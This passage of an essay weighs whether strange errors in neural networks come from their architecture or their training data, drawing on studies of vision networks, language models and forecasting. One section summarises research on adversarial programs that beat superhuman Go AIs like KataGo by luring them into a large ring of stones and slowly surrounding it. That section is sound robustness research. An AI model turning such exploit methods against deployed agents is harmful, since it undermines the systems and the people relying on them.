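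He also warned that removing one source of variation can increase the total variation, as it does here. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 166 across the four combinations of design and diet. It rises to 196 if every network trains on diet 1, because the two designs differ most on that diet.

Lewontin was criticizing writers who took a high heritability, meaning a large share of variation that goes with genes, as a sign that better surroundings could do little. He replied that a trait can be completely heritable in a population and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. Otherwise doctors could never treat inborn errors of metabolism such as phenylketonuria. Likewise, even if architecture accounts for a large share of the variation in machine errors, better training might still help.

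Shares have a stable meaning only when the effects of architecture and diet add up. Two designs would then differ by the same amount on every diet, and it wouldn't matter which diets the study included. The claim that architecture and data contribute additively to networks' errors is therefore strong, and the regression on distorted images already gave reason to doubt it for accuracy. Lewontin adds that studies of a narrow range of conditions usually underestimate interactions. When biologists raised genetically distinct groups of fruit flies at three temperatures, the survival curves of many groups crossed, so which group survived best depended on the temperature.

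Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that nobody can say how much each cause contributed to a single case, but holds that one cause may still account for more of the variation in a population. He objects to using analysis of variance to measure this. On this view, "diet matters more than architecture" can be a sensible claim about a particular collection of networks, but not about networks in general or any single mistake.

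### One skill, several sources

The same ability can also come from either side. People recognise an object wherever it appears in their field of view, and many writers have credited convolutional networks with this ability by design, because the same filters run across the whole picture. Convolution guarantees something weaker. If *T* shifts a picture *x*, and *f* is the layer's response, then

*f*(*Tx*) = *T f*(*x*)

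which means that the response moves along with the object. Recognising an object anywhere requires the network's final answer to stay the same, *f*(*Tx*) = *f*(*x*), and the later layers don't ensure that.

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trained seven convolutional networks on small pictures that always appeared at the same spot near the left edge of a black canvas. Once the networks got at least 95% right, they tested them with the same pictures across the canvas. Most networks that started from random weights, with the exception of DenseNet-121, recognised the pictures only near the original spot, and AlexNet and VGG16 did no better than guessing overall. But every network pretrained on ImageNet did better in new places than the same architecture started from random weights, even though the pictures showed handwritten characters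 and items of clothing, which look little like ImageNet photographs.

Architecture could also supply the skill. When Biscione and Bowers averaged each filter's responses over the whole image before the final decision, VGG16 reached 98% without any earlier training. ResNet-50 has the same averaging step but still failed, and they could not explain why.

They suspect that the ImageNet networks learned the skill from random cropping, which shows the same object in many positions. Other work supports this. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) found that altering the training pictures mattered more than the architectural choices researchers usually discuss, and *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) found that random crops made the middle and later layers respond more consistently to shifted pictures. Hermann and colleagues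 found that random cropping also lowers shape bias, so this routine part of the training diet makes networks more like people in handling shifted objects but less like them in relying on shape.

Training data can also remove a network's ability to recognise an object wherever it appears. One group of networks learned to recognise three-dimensional objects all over the canvas, then received further training on the same objects in one place. Their accuracy across the canvas fell from at least 95% to about 80%, apparently because they had learned to ignore the areas where objects no longer appeared.

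Transformers lack convolution's built-in treatment of space, yet after training they can respond to shifts in an image more consistently than convolutional networks do. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) compared hundreds of trained image models and found that larger and more accurate models were generally more consistent, whatever their architecture. Much of the inconsistency came from steps that both designs share. When a network simplifies its internal picture, fine patterns can turn into false coarse ones, which move by the wrong distance when the input image shifts. Convolutional networks therefore lose part of their expected advantage.

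Training data can sometimes produce a design feature. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) describes networks in which every unit could connect to the whole input. After training on suitable images, each unit responded to a small patch, the patches together covered the image, and the filters matched those of a convolutional network trained on the same task. This happened only when the images had complex local structure like that of natural images. Someone who saw only the trained network could easily conclude that its designers had built in the filters.

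### The price of each route

These results don't make design and data interchangeable in every way, because one may require far more resources than the other. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict how several solid objects fall and collide. Rotating the whole scene, gravity included, should rotate the prediction in the same way. One network had this symmetry built into its layers, and another had to learn it.

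With few training examples, the built-in symmetry helped a great deal. The ordinary transformer largely caught up when it trained for long enough on rotated, shifted and mirrored copies of the examples. However, when Brehmer and colleagues varied the amount of computation a thousandfold, with practically unlimited data, the network with the built-in symmetry predicted better at every level. But they counted theoretical arithmetic operations, and two networks with the same count could differ as much as tenfold in training time. Which network does better therefore depends partly on whether the limit is on examples, operations or hours. The developers of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, built symmetry into its second version and relied on altered copies of the training examples for the third.

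Architecture also affects what a model learns from its data. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on three-dimensional shapes, represented as sets of points, and a limited number of altered copies. It readily learned to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of size, and largely still did so when these were bigger than any in its training. Combinations of these changes were harder, and distortions that alter angles, such as shearing a shape sideways, were harder still, even with many altered copies. A simpler network that processes each point separately before pooling the results dropped almost to chance accuracy on large shifts.

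Part of the reason lies in how a transformer relates two points, **x**_i and **x**_j. It gives each pair a score proportional to

**x**_i · *B* **x**_j

where *B* is a grid of learned numbers. If training makes *B* simply multiply every coordinate by the same number, the score depends only on the lengths of **x**_i and **x**_j and the angle between them. Rotation leaves all of these unchanged, so the scores stay the same. In the trained transformer, they did stay nearly the same as the shapes turned. Shearing changes lengths and angles, so this solution doesn't work for it. The builders gave the transformer a form of scoring in which ignoring rotation is easy to learn, and the rotated copies gave it a reason to learn it.

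### An ability that needed both

Sometimes neither the architecture nor the training data is enough on its own. Large language models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. Lake and Baroni's network had practised this on thousands of invented languages, but language models learn to do it from ordinary text. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked whether the transformer or the text was responsible.

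The experiment used handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels, followed by one more character for the network to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could succeed either by storing the labels in its weights or by looking back at the examples. The test used two characters new to the network, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Only a network that looked back at the examples could get more than half of these right.

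Transformers learned to look back at the examples only when the training data had two properties. Characters had to come in bursts, meaning that a character that appeared in a sequence tended to appear there several times, and there had to be many rare characters. Words and names in ordinary text follow the same pattern. More bursts, or an increase from 100 kinds of character to 1,600, made the transformers rely more on the examples and less on stored labels. With a moderately skewed distribution, in which a few characters are common and most are rare, one transformer could use both the examples and stored labels.

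Chan and colleagues then replaced the transformer with two kinds of recurrent network that had the same number of layers and weights and the same layer width. The recurrent networks never did better than chance across many different training settings, even on data that worked for transformers.

With bursty data, the architecture determined whether the ability appeared, and with a transformer, the data determined it. Either factor can therefore get full credit, depending on which comparison is used. The transformer was compared with only two older kinds of recurrent network, and a different architecture or training diet might also have produced the ability.

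The experiment also shows training data overriding a model's early preference. During training, recalling stored labels and looking back at the examples gave the same answers, so only inductive bias could favour one method over the other. Some transformers relied on the examples early in training, then moved towards stored labels as the same characters kept returning.

### Where does an animal's training begin?

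The builders of a network know its weights before training, but an animal has no such obvious starting point. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome specifies, not from clever learning. Spiders hatch ready to hunt. Species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

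However, this wiring is itself a product of evolution, which Zador describes as an outer loop around each animal's own learning. Evolution picks up regularities of the world from the successes and failures of countless individuals, with the number of offspring as the reward. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name for training artificial networks as "supervised learning", because training has to do the work of both loops.

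If evolution counts as training, a person's inborn visual habits come from a very long training diet, and little in the brain is left to call architecture. If evolution counts as design, the architecture includes everything a newborn inherits from its ancestors' experience. By the same reasoning, a network's architecture should include any weights it inherits from earlier training. Biscione and Bowers similarly describe people who come to a laboratory as already "pretrained" on the natural world.

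The inheritance differs in size, though. The human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ in total. Identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome can hold at most about a gigabyte, hundreds of thousands of times less. It must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain, and Zador suggests that this "genomic bottleneck" favours general rules that work in many situations. Inheriting trained weights seems more like inheriting a parent's adult brain than a parent's genes, because the network usually receives all or most of the connections directly, including any shortcuts they contain.

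Data can shape a network's architecture in a similar way. Zador compares convolution to the kind of inborn constraint we would expect evolution to produce. Engineers kept designs that did well on standard collections of photographs and dropped others, so those photographs influenced the design before any particular network trained on them. Infant eyesight is another borderline case. It is a feature of a baby's body, but in Lu and colleagues' networks it is a feature of the input.

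We can still agree on a starting point for a comparison, such as hatching for a chick and random weights for a network, but we then have to state what each learner already has at that point. Otherwise, people who blame "architecture" for a machine's errors may be comparing a newborn brain shaped by evolution with a network shaped only by its builders' choices.

### Which side is the objective on?

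If we count everything outside the learner as diet, the objective is part of the diet. This convention works well for networks, whose builders write the objective into the training program, but badly for animals, whose goals are inside them. Karpathy's list of what drives animals includes fear, curiosity and self-preservation, all of which evolution built in. He counts the objective as a separate difference, so he doesn't have to assign it to either architecture or diet.

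The chick experiments show why the classification matters. If the networks' reward was a poor substitute for a chick's attachment to its object, a diet theorist can say that the networks had the wrong training, and an architecture theorist can describe the same fact by saying that attachment is part of how chicks are made.

Researchers also can't always vary a model's objective and design separately. A language model trained to predict the next word must be blocked from using the words that follow, while one trained to fill in blanks needs the words on both sides. So when fill-in-the-blank models resisted the reversal curse better, they differed from next-word models in both their objective and which parts of the input each position could use.

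A training objective can serve the same purpose as symmetric layers or altered training pictures. Santos-Escriche and colleagues point to systems whose loss penalizes them for failing to respect the symmetry of the problem. If a network gives the same answer when a picture is rotated, the cause could therefore be its layers, its examples or its objective, and researchers may not be able to tell which from its answers alone.

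### Pylyshyn's test

In his 1980 article *Computation and cognition*, Pylyshyn, Fodor's partner in the dispute over systematicity, distinguished the mind's fixed capacities, its "functional architecture", from the representations and procedures it uses on particular occasions. He held that a capacity belongs to the architecture only if beliefs, goals and knowledge can't influence it, and he called such capacities cognitively impenetrable.

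Pylyshyn developed the test in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of a later book. Suppose people take longer to imagine an object moving when they believe it is heavy. The timing makes sense given their belief, so a fixed mechanism for mental images can't fully explain it. An influence counts in the test only if it is rationally connected to the content of a belief. Illness or depression may change how a mind works, but the change doesn't follow logically from what the person thinks. Pylyshyn accepts that illness and maturation, and perhaps long practice, can change the architecture itself.

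Someone who sees a cat in elephant skin will probably say "cat", but could say "elephant" if an experimenter asked about the skin. By this test, part of the human preference for shape is a choice about how to answer. The Müller-Lyer illusion persists when people know the lines are the same length, so the test places it in the architecture, even if people acquired it by growing up around corners.

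The test fits this dispute poorly because it sorts capacities by what can change them now, while the dispute is about where machine errors come from. An ordinary image classifier cannot take in beliefs, so its preference for texture would count as architecture, even though a different training diet removes much of it.

Writing something in a language model's prompt is the closest equivalent to telling a person something. The reversal curse affects facts stored in the weights but not facts in the prompt. Applied to models, Pylyshyn's test separates what a prompt can change from what it can't. The transformer's design and its past training both count as impenetrable, so the test can't distinguish between them.

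The wording of the category descriptions changed CLIP's shape bias, but it gave CLIP no reason to prefer texture, so this is not the rational kind of influence Pylyshyn meant. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* also requires the influence of beliefs to be direct. A person who distrusts their eyes and uses a ruler hasn't changed how their vision works, and a model that follows an instruction to write out a word's letters before counting them may be doing something similar.

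Pylyshyn held that no single method, including his own test, can guarantee that a researcher has found the basic operations of a mind, and that what counts as basic depends partly on the theory. His test can still help identify which errors a user can fix by explaining the task better, but an engineer can't use it to decide whether to change the network or the data.

### Asking which change removes the error

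We can still ask the narrower question of which change removes a particular error, and over what range of designs and diets. In the invented example, changing either the design or the diet removes most of network A's errors on diet 1, but neither change makes much difference to network B on diet 2. These statements don't assign shares of the errors to architecture and diet, and they stay true whatever mixture of networks a study includes.

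Lewontin similarly wanted biologists to study the norm of reaction, a table that gives the result for every combination of genotype and environment, as the two-by-two table does for two networks. Such tables are very hard to get for people, because nobody can raise the same person in several environments. They are far easier to get for networks, because researchers can start many copies of a design from the same random weights and train each on a different diet.

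Several results already take this form, such as the comparison of position markers on the copying task and Lu and colleagues' test of nine designs on the same training diet. Such results are more useful than an answer of "architecture" or "data" alone, because they also indicate where a remedy is likely to stop working.

Lewontin also distinguished asking what kind of case something is from asking how much each cause contributed to it, two questions that people often confuse. A doctor can sensibly ask the first question, for example whether a patient's disorder comes from one rare gene or from common genes in unusual surroundings. Crawford and colleagues similarly sorted adversarial attacks into two kinds. Asking which kind of mistake a machine made can therefore make sense even when asking what percentage of it came from architecture or training doesn't.

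The modest question also has weaknesses. A table covers only the designs and diets people have tried, so a new design or diet can overturn the conclusion, as new position markers did for long addition. Lewontin's complaint that analysis of variance measures causes only by their effects still applies, because researchers have no common scale for comparing changes in design with changes in diet.

To separate architecture from training diet, researchers would need to study two learners, a human brain and a network, after each of two diets, a human childhood and a machine's training set. They know a lot about people after a human childhood and about networks after machine training. They have begun to train networks on more childlike input, but no one will raise a child on a machine's diet. The closest substitute is chicks raised in controlled chambers, but they are a different species, and the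 chambers provide much poorer input than a modern training set.

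## What does each explanation predict for more capable systems?

More capable systems usually have more data, larger networks, new designs and new objectives. The two explanations make different predictions about which of these changes should make the strange errors go away, so each change developers make is a rough test of them.

### Predictions that could fail

The objective belongs to the training diet, but it leads to different predictions from the data, so it has its own row here.

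| If the main cause is | Broader data | A new design, same data | A new objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| the data | Errors shrink | Different designs share the errors that remain | Errors stay much the same |
| the architecture | Errors persist | Errors change | Errors persist |
| the objective | Errors persist | Different designs share the errors that remain | New errors replace old ones |

"Broader" means that the data include the kind of case a system gets wrong. A billion more sharp, labelled photographs wouldn't test the diet explanation, since they would have the same gaps as the first million.

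When a prediction fails, a defender of the diet explanation can say that the new data weren't broad enough, and a defender of the architecture explanation can say that the new design wasn't different enough. A failed prediction is therefore stronger evidence against an explanation if somebody specified the data or the design in advance.

Small experiments have already tested some of the table's predictions. The developmental diet reduced the texture preference in nine designs, as the data row predicts, and new position markers changed which sums a transformer could do, as the architecture row predicts. Large systems are harder to interpret because their developers change several things at once and often don't publish the details.

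### Vision networks and the primate brain

For years, the more accurately an image network classified photographs, the better it predicted how neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, would respond to pictures. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that this relationship has reversed. In each of three comparisons, they found that similarity to primates rose with accuracy up to a point, then fell as accuracy kept rising.

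| What they compared | Where the trend turned |
|---|---|
| Predicted and recorded responses of neurons to pictures | About 70% accuracy on ImageNet, at a recurrent network called VOneGRCNN-52e-full |
| Predicted and recorded responses to different parts of one picture | TResNet, a version of ResNet that runs fast on graphics processors |
| The parts of a picture that networks and people rely on | A Wide ResNet50 with adversarial training |

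At the first turning point, the networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Later networks were more accurate but explained less of it. Of the hundreds of networks in the second comparison, 111 were about as accurate as people at classifying photographs, and four were more accurate. EVA-02, a 2023 network that beats people at this task, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

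To find out which choices mattered, Linsley and colleagues split the networks by accuracy at TResNet and ran an analysis of variance on each group. They tested design (convolution or transformer, number of layers, number of weights, input size) and training (ImageNet alone, a far larger collection of pictures first, or pictures with text). Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and larger training sets went with better predictions of the neurons. Among the more accurate ones, no choice of design or data explained the differences. When they compared the networks with people, the links between training and human-like strategies also disappeared in the more accurate group.

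This counts against the simplest diet prediction, because adding more pictures from the internet stopped bringing networks closer to primates. It doesn't support the architecture explanation either, since the choice between convolution and transformer made no detectable difference. But the null result is fairly weak evidence. Lewontin warned that an analysis of variance describes only the population in the study, and every network in this one finished its training on ImageNet's labels. If that last stage determines how a network does the task, differences in the earlier stages would hardly show.

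A network's errors could also become more like a human's while its internal responses become less like a monkey's. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues found that more accurate models made more human-like errors on sketches, silhouettes and some other altered pictures.

Linsley and colleagues suspect that the most accurate networks use clues that matter little to people, such as backgrounds, watermarks and labels visible in the picture. This is a diet explanation, and they propose replacing still photographs from the internet with realistic, moving scenes that a network can explore. They point out that harmonisation, their group's method of training on human maps, already improves the match with neurons. But they don't think data will supply everything, because they find it hard to imagine a network developing either the noise or the orderly maps found in a brain's neurons unless someone builds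 them in.

### Do hard tasks leave only a few solutions?

Some researchers expect the strange errors to fade without any special effort. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as networks improve, they come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when they learn from different data with different objectives. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so networks that get good enough at predicting either should come to represent that world in similar ways.

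The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins make a related argument about brains. Many mechanisms can perform an easy task, but few can perform a hard one. If a network and a brain both master a hard task, they have probably arrived at similar mechanisms, whatever their starting points.

If these arguments are right, architecture and diet both matter less as systems improve, because different systems end up alike. Only the first half of the trend in Linsley and colleagues' data fits this. Someone who accepts the argument could reply that higher ImageNet accuracy stops requiring better vision at some point. Beyond about 70%, a network may improve mostly by learning how the labellers chose between similar categories, which is no use to a monkey. Cao and Yamins's argument would then apply only to systems that share a hard task, such as getting around in a cluttered world. This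 saves the argument but makes it a version of the diet explanation, since learners would end up alike because they had the same problem and enough experience of it.

The argument also applies more to successes than to failures. If a problem has few good solutions, capable systems should agree when they are right. This gives no reason to expect them to agree when they are wrong, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. Researchers can check this by comparing which wrong answers language models choose.

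### Language models that share wrong answers

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted error consistency for multiple-choice questions. Their version no longer counts two models as agreeing when they give different wrong answers, and it uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. For each question, observed agreement is

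Σ *p*₁(*o*) · *p*₂(*o*), summed over the options *o*

If one model gives option A a probability of 0.7 and option B 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, their agreement on the question is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Averaging over all questions gives c_obs. The rest of the calculation works as in Cohen's kappa, so 0 again means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 language models on two large sets of questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions produced only slightly more overlap than easy ones, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

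Goel and colleagues also ran a small test of architecture using Mamba, a design that keeps a running summary of the text as it reads, whereas a transformer looks back over all the earlier words. They compared a Mamba model and a transformer, both from the developer of the Falcon models, with each other and with transformers of similar accuracy from two other families, Llama and Mistral. They tested both base models and instruction-tuned models, which have had further training in following requests.

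| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer (same developer, different design) | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama or Mistral (different developer, same design) | 0.04 and 0.02 | 0.17 and 0.16 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama or Mistral (different developer, different design) | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.07 and 0.06 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, and that changing it may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse. The base-model results support this, since two Falcon models, one Mamba and one transformer, overlapped more than two transformers from different developers. The instruction-tuned models showed the reverse. In both groups, the Mamba model also overlapped with outside transformers less than half as much as the Falcon transformer did, as the architecture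 explanation predicts. The test included only one Mamba model, so it can't settle the question.

The same table bears on the prediction about objectives. Instruction tuning raised the overlap between the Falcon transformer and the outside transformers at least fourfold, although the designs stayed the same, so the new training seems to have produced new, shared errors. But instruction tuning changes the objective and the data together, and Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data. The measure itself could also explain some of the rise. Two models that spread their probability thinly over ten options score near 0, so if tuning concentrates each model's probability on one answer, their overlap can grow even when their preferences haven't changed.

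*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure on more models, counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Across 349 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice among the wrong options. Across 71 models on another, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33%.

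They then used regression to estimate which factors were associated with higher agreement. On the larger leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. If two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their estimated agreement was about 5 points higher. On the smaller leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy was associated with an increase of about 13.5 points, and a shared company with an increase of only 2.2. More accurate models therefore agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different base architectures.

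The 7.6 points are not a safe estimate of the effect of design, because the leaderboard lists companies' own models alongside versions that other people made by training those models further. Two adapted versions of one Llama model have the same base architecture, but they also started from the same weights, and so from the same training text. Similarly, a company tends to reuse its data, tuning methods and designs across its models. Because these factors nearly always occur together, the regression can't separate their effects.

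Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. One could be derived from the other, or both could have learned from the same material, but only the companies would know.

Some of the agreement between models may be ordinary. A good multiple-choice question has one wrong option that looks nearly right. Competent test-takers who miss the question will tend to choose that option, while weak ones will guess. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that both their measure and Goel and colleagues' treat all wrong options alike. Giving the same questions to people of varying ability would show how much of the convergence is ordinary. If good students also converge on the tempting option, the trend may have more to do with exam questions than with transformers.

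### Three forecasters with similar errors

Forecasting avoids the problem of tempting options, because the only possible outcomes are yes and no. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All the outcomes were already known. The error on each question is

*e* = *p* − *o*

where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors of the three pairs of models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Removing 154 questions whose answers the models had probably met in training barely changed the mean. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen.

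Spiro concludes that the three models behave like one forecaster with some noise added, and suggests three causes. The models learned from much the same internet text, their developers trained them on human feedback in similar ways, and all three are transformers. The study doesn't try to separate these causes, which can't be done by comparing three finished models.

The correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because both errors in a pair contain the same outcome. Imagine two forecasters who choose their probabilities at random between 0 and 1, without consulting each other, on events that happen half the time. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 1/12. The errors of the two forecasters would therefore correlate at

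(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

even though they share nothing except the questions. The real models forecast much better than that, so 0.75 isn't the right baseline for them, but a figure of 0.77 clearly can't serve as a measure of shared bias. A better comparison would give people the same questions and calculate their correlation in the same way. Spiro instead cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people from earlier research.

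Spiro also sorted the questions into five topics and compared the models' average bias on each with that of Metaculus's human forecasters before ChatGPT appeared. The two sets of biases correlated at 0.87. On technology questions, for instance, both groups overestimated the chance of an event by about 25 percentage points. Spiro infers that the models picked up human biases from human writing. If so, training on human text would make some machine errors less alien, which is compatible with the diet explanation but not with a strong architecture explanation. However, five topics are very few, and the resemblance vanished on later questions, though there were only 60 of those.

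### Go programs that lose to odd strategies

Go programs make a good test of strong systems because the best ones clearly play better than people. KataGo, a leading free program, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and learned mainly by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes training another program to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The opposing program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late.

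Extra search doesn't reliably protect KataGo, since the attack worked even when it examined up to ten million positions per move. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy and convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs without a computer's help. So the weakness isn't specific to one network, unlike the bugs Nakkiran found in image classifiers.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training, eventually in a few tenths of a percent of the games it played against itself. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports what happened when researchers trained new opponents against the improved versions:

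- The strongest version from the end of 2023 lost 91% of games to an opponent that led it to give away two stones again and again. KataGo was examining 512 positions per move, and this trick became less effective when it examined many more.
- A stronger version from May 2024 lost 56% of games to a new form of the ring attack, while examining 65,536 positions per move.

The researchers also replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, and that program remained vulnerable too. They had good reason to suspect convolution, because small filters process the board in patches, while recognizing that a ring of stones is in danger requires following it all the way round. The transformer can relate distant points directly, so its failure counts against this architectural explanation. The cause could still be something both networks share, such as passing information through their layers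 once per position.

Retraining on the ring positions left other forms of the attack open, which counts somewhat against the diet explanation. But those positions made up only a few tenths of a percent of the training data, and the rest stayed the same. A program that learns by playing itself meets only opponents with its own blind spots. If neither side ever surrounds a ring, overlooking the danger never loses a game, so training doesn't correct it. The objective is then part of the problem, because it rewards beating a copy of oneself rather than playing well against any opponent. This account explains why the weakness survived a change of design, but testing it would require a program trained very differently.

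The comparison with people is also a little unfair. The attacking programs trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, and no human champion faces a rival who can practice against an exact, unchanging copy of them. If such a copy existed, an attacker might find odd strategies that beat it too. A person who lost a large ring of stones would presumably watch for rings in the next game, but KataGo's weights stay the same until its developers train it again.

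### Questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, comes closest to a direct count of strange errors in general-purpose models. It collects 544 questions that are easy for people but that leading models have got wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

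The top five of 18 models now answer 96% to 98% of these questions correctly on a single try, and with four tries they got every question right at least once. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer a whole family correctly on repeated tries, and some weaker models did far worse. In Firestone's terms, the strongest models seem to have the competence to answer nearly all of these questions, but their performance is inconsistent.

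Perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. Both explanations are consistent with this. If architecture is the cause, a model's first layers may lose visual details that more reasoning can't recover. If training diet is the cause, models may miss such details because the captions they learn from seldom mention things like which mug has no steam.

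Kelly and colleagues kept a question for their exam only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had missed it in four tries and the mistake would look absurd to people. The exam can therefore show where strange errors cluster but not how common they are. It also leaves out any mistake that people would make too.

Other tests from the autumn of 2026 show that different models tend to fail on pictures for the same reasons. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 visual tasks. It attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring what a picture implies but doesn't show, and 5% to abstract reasoning. On tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models in the original comparison failed the same 461 of 2,876 items (16%) on all three tries. These results fit the prediction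 that different systems trained on similar data share their remaining errors. They would also fit a shared limit in how these models process pictures, and some of the 461 items may be hard for people too.

The models' strengths overlap less. After *HumanSightBench* added GPT-6 Astra, that model led outright on 11 of 21 visual abilities but trailed Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception. On *FlowBench*, GPT-6 Astra beat people by 7.0 points on questions such as which of two things is closer. Its lead was about twice as large on questions about nearness, which depend on a threshold in centimetres. Two participants found it unnatural to judge centimetres from a single picture. People get little practice at this in everyday life, so on these questions the human errors may be the ones that come from a narrow training diet.
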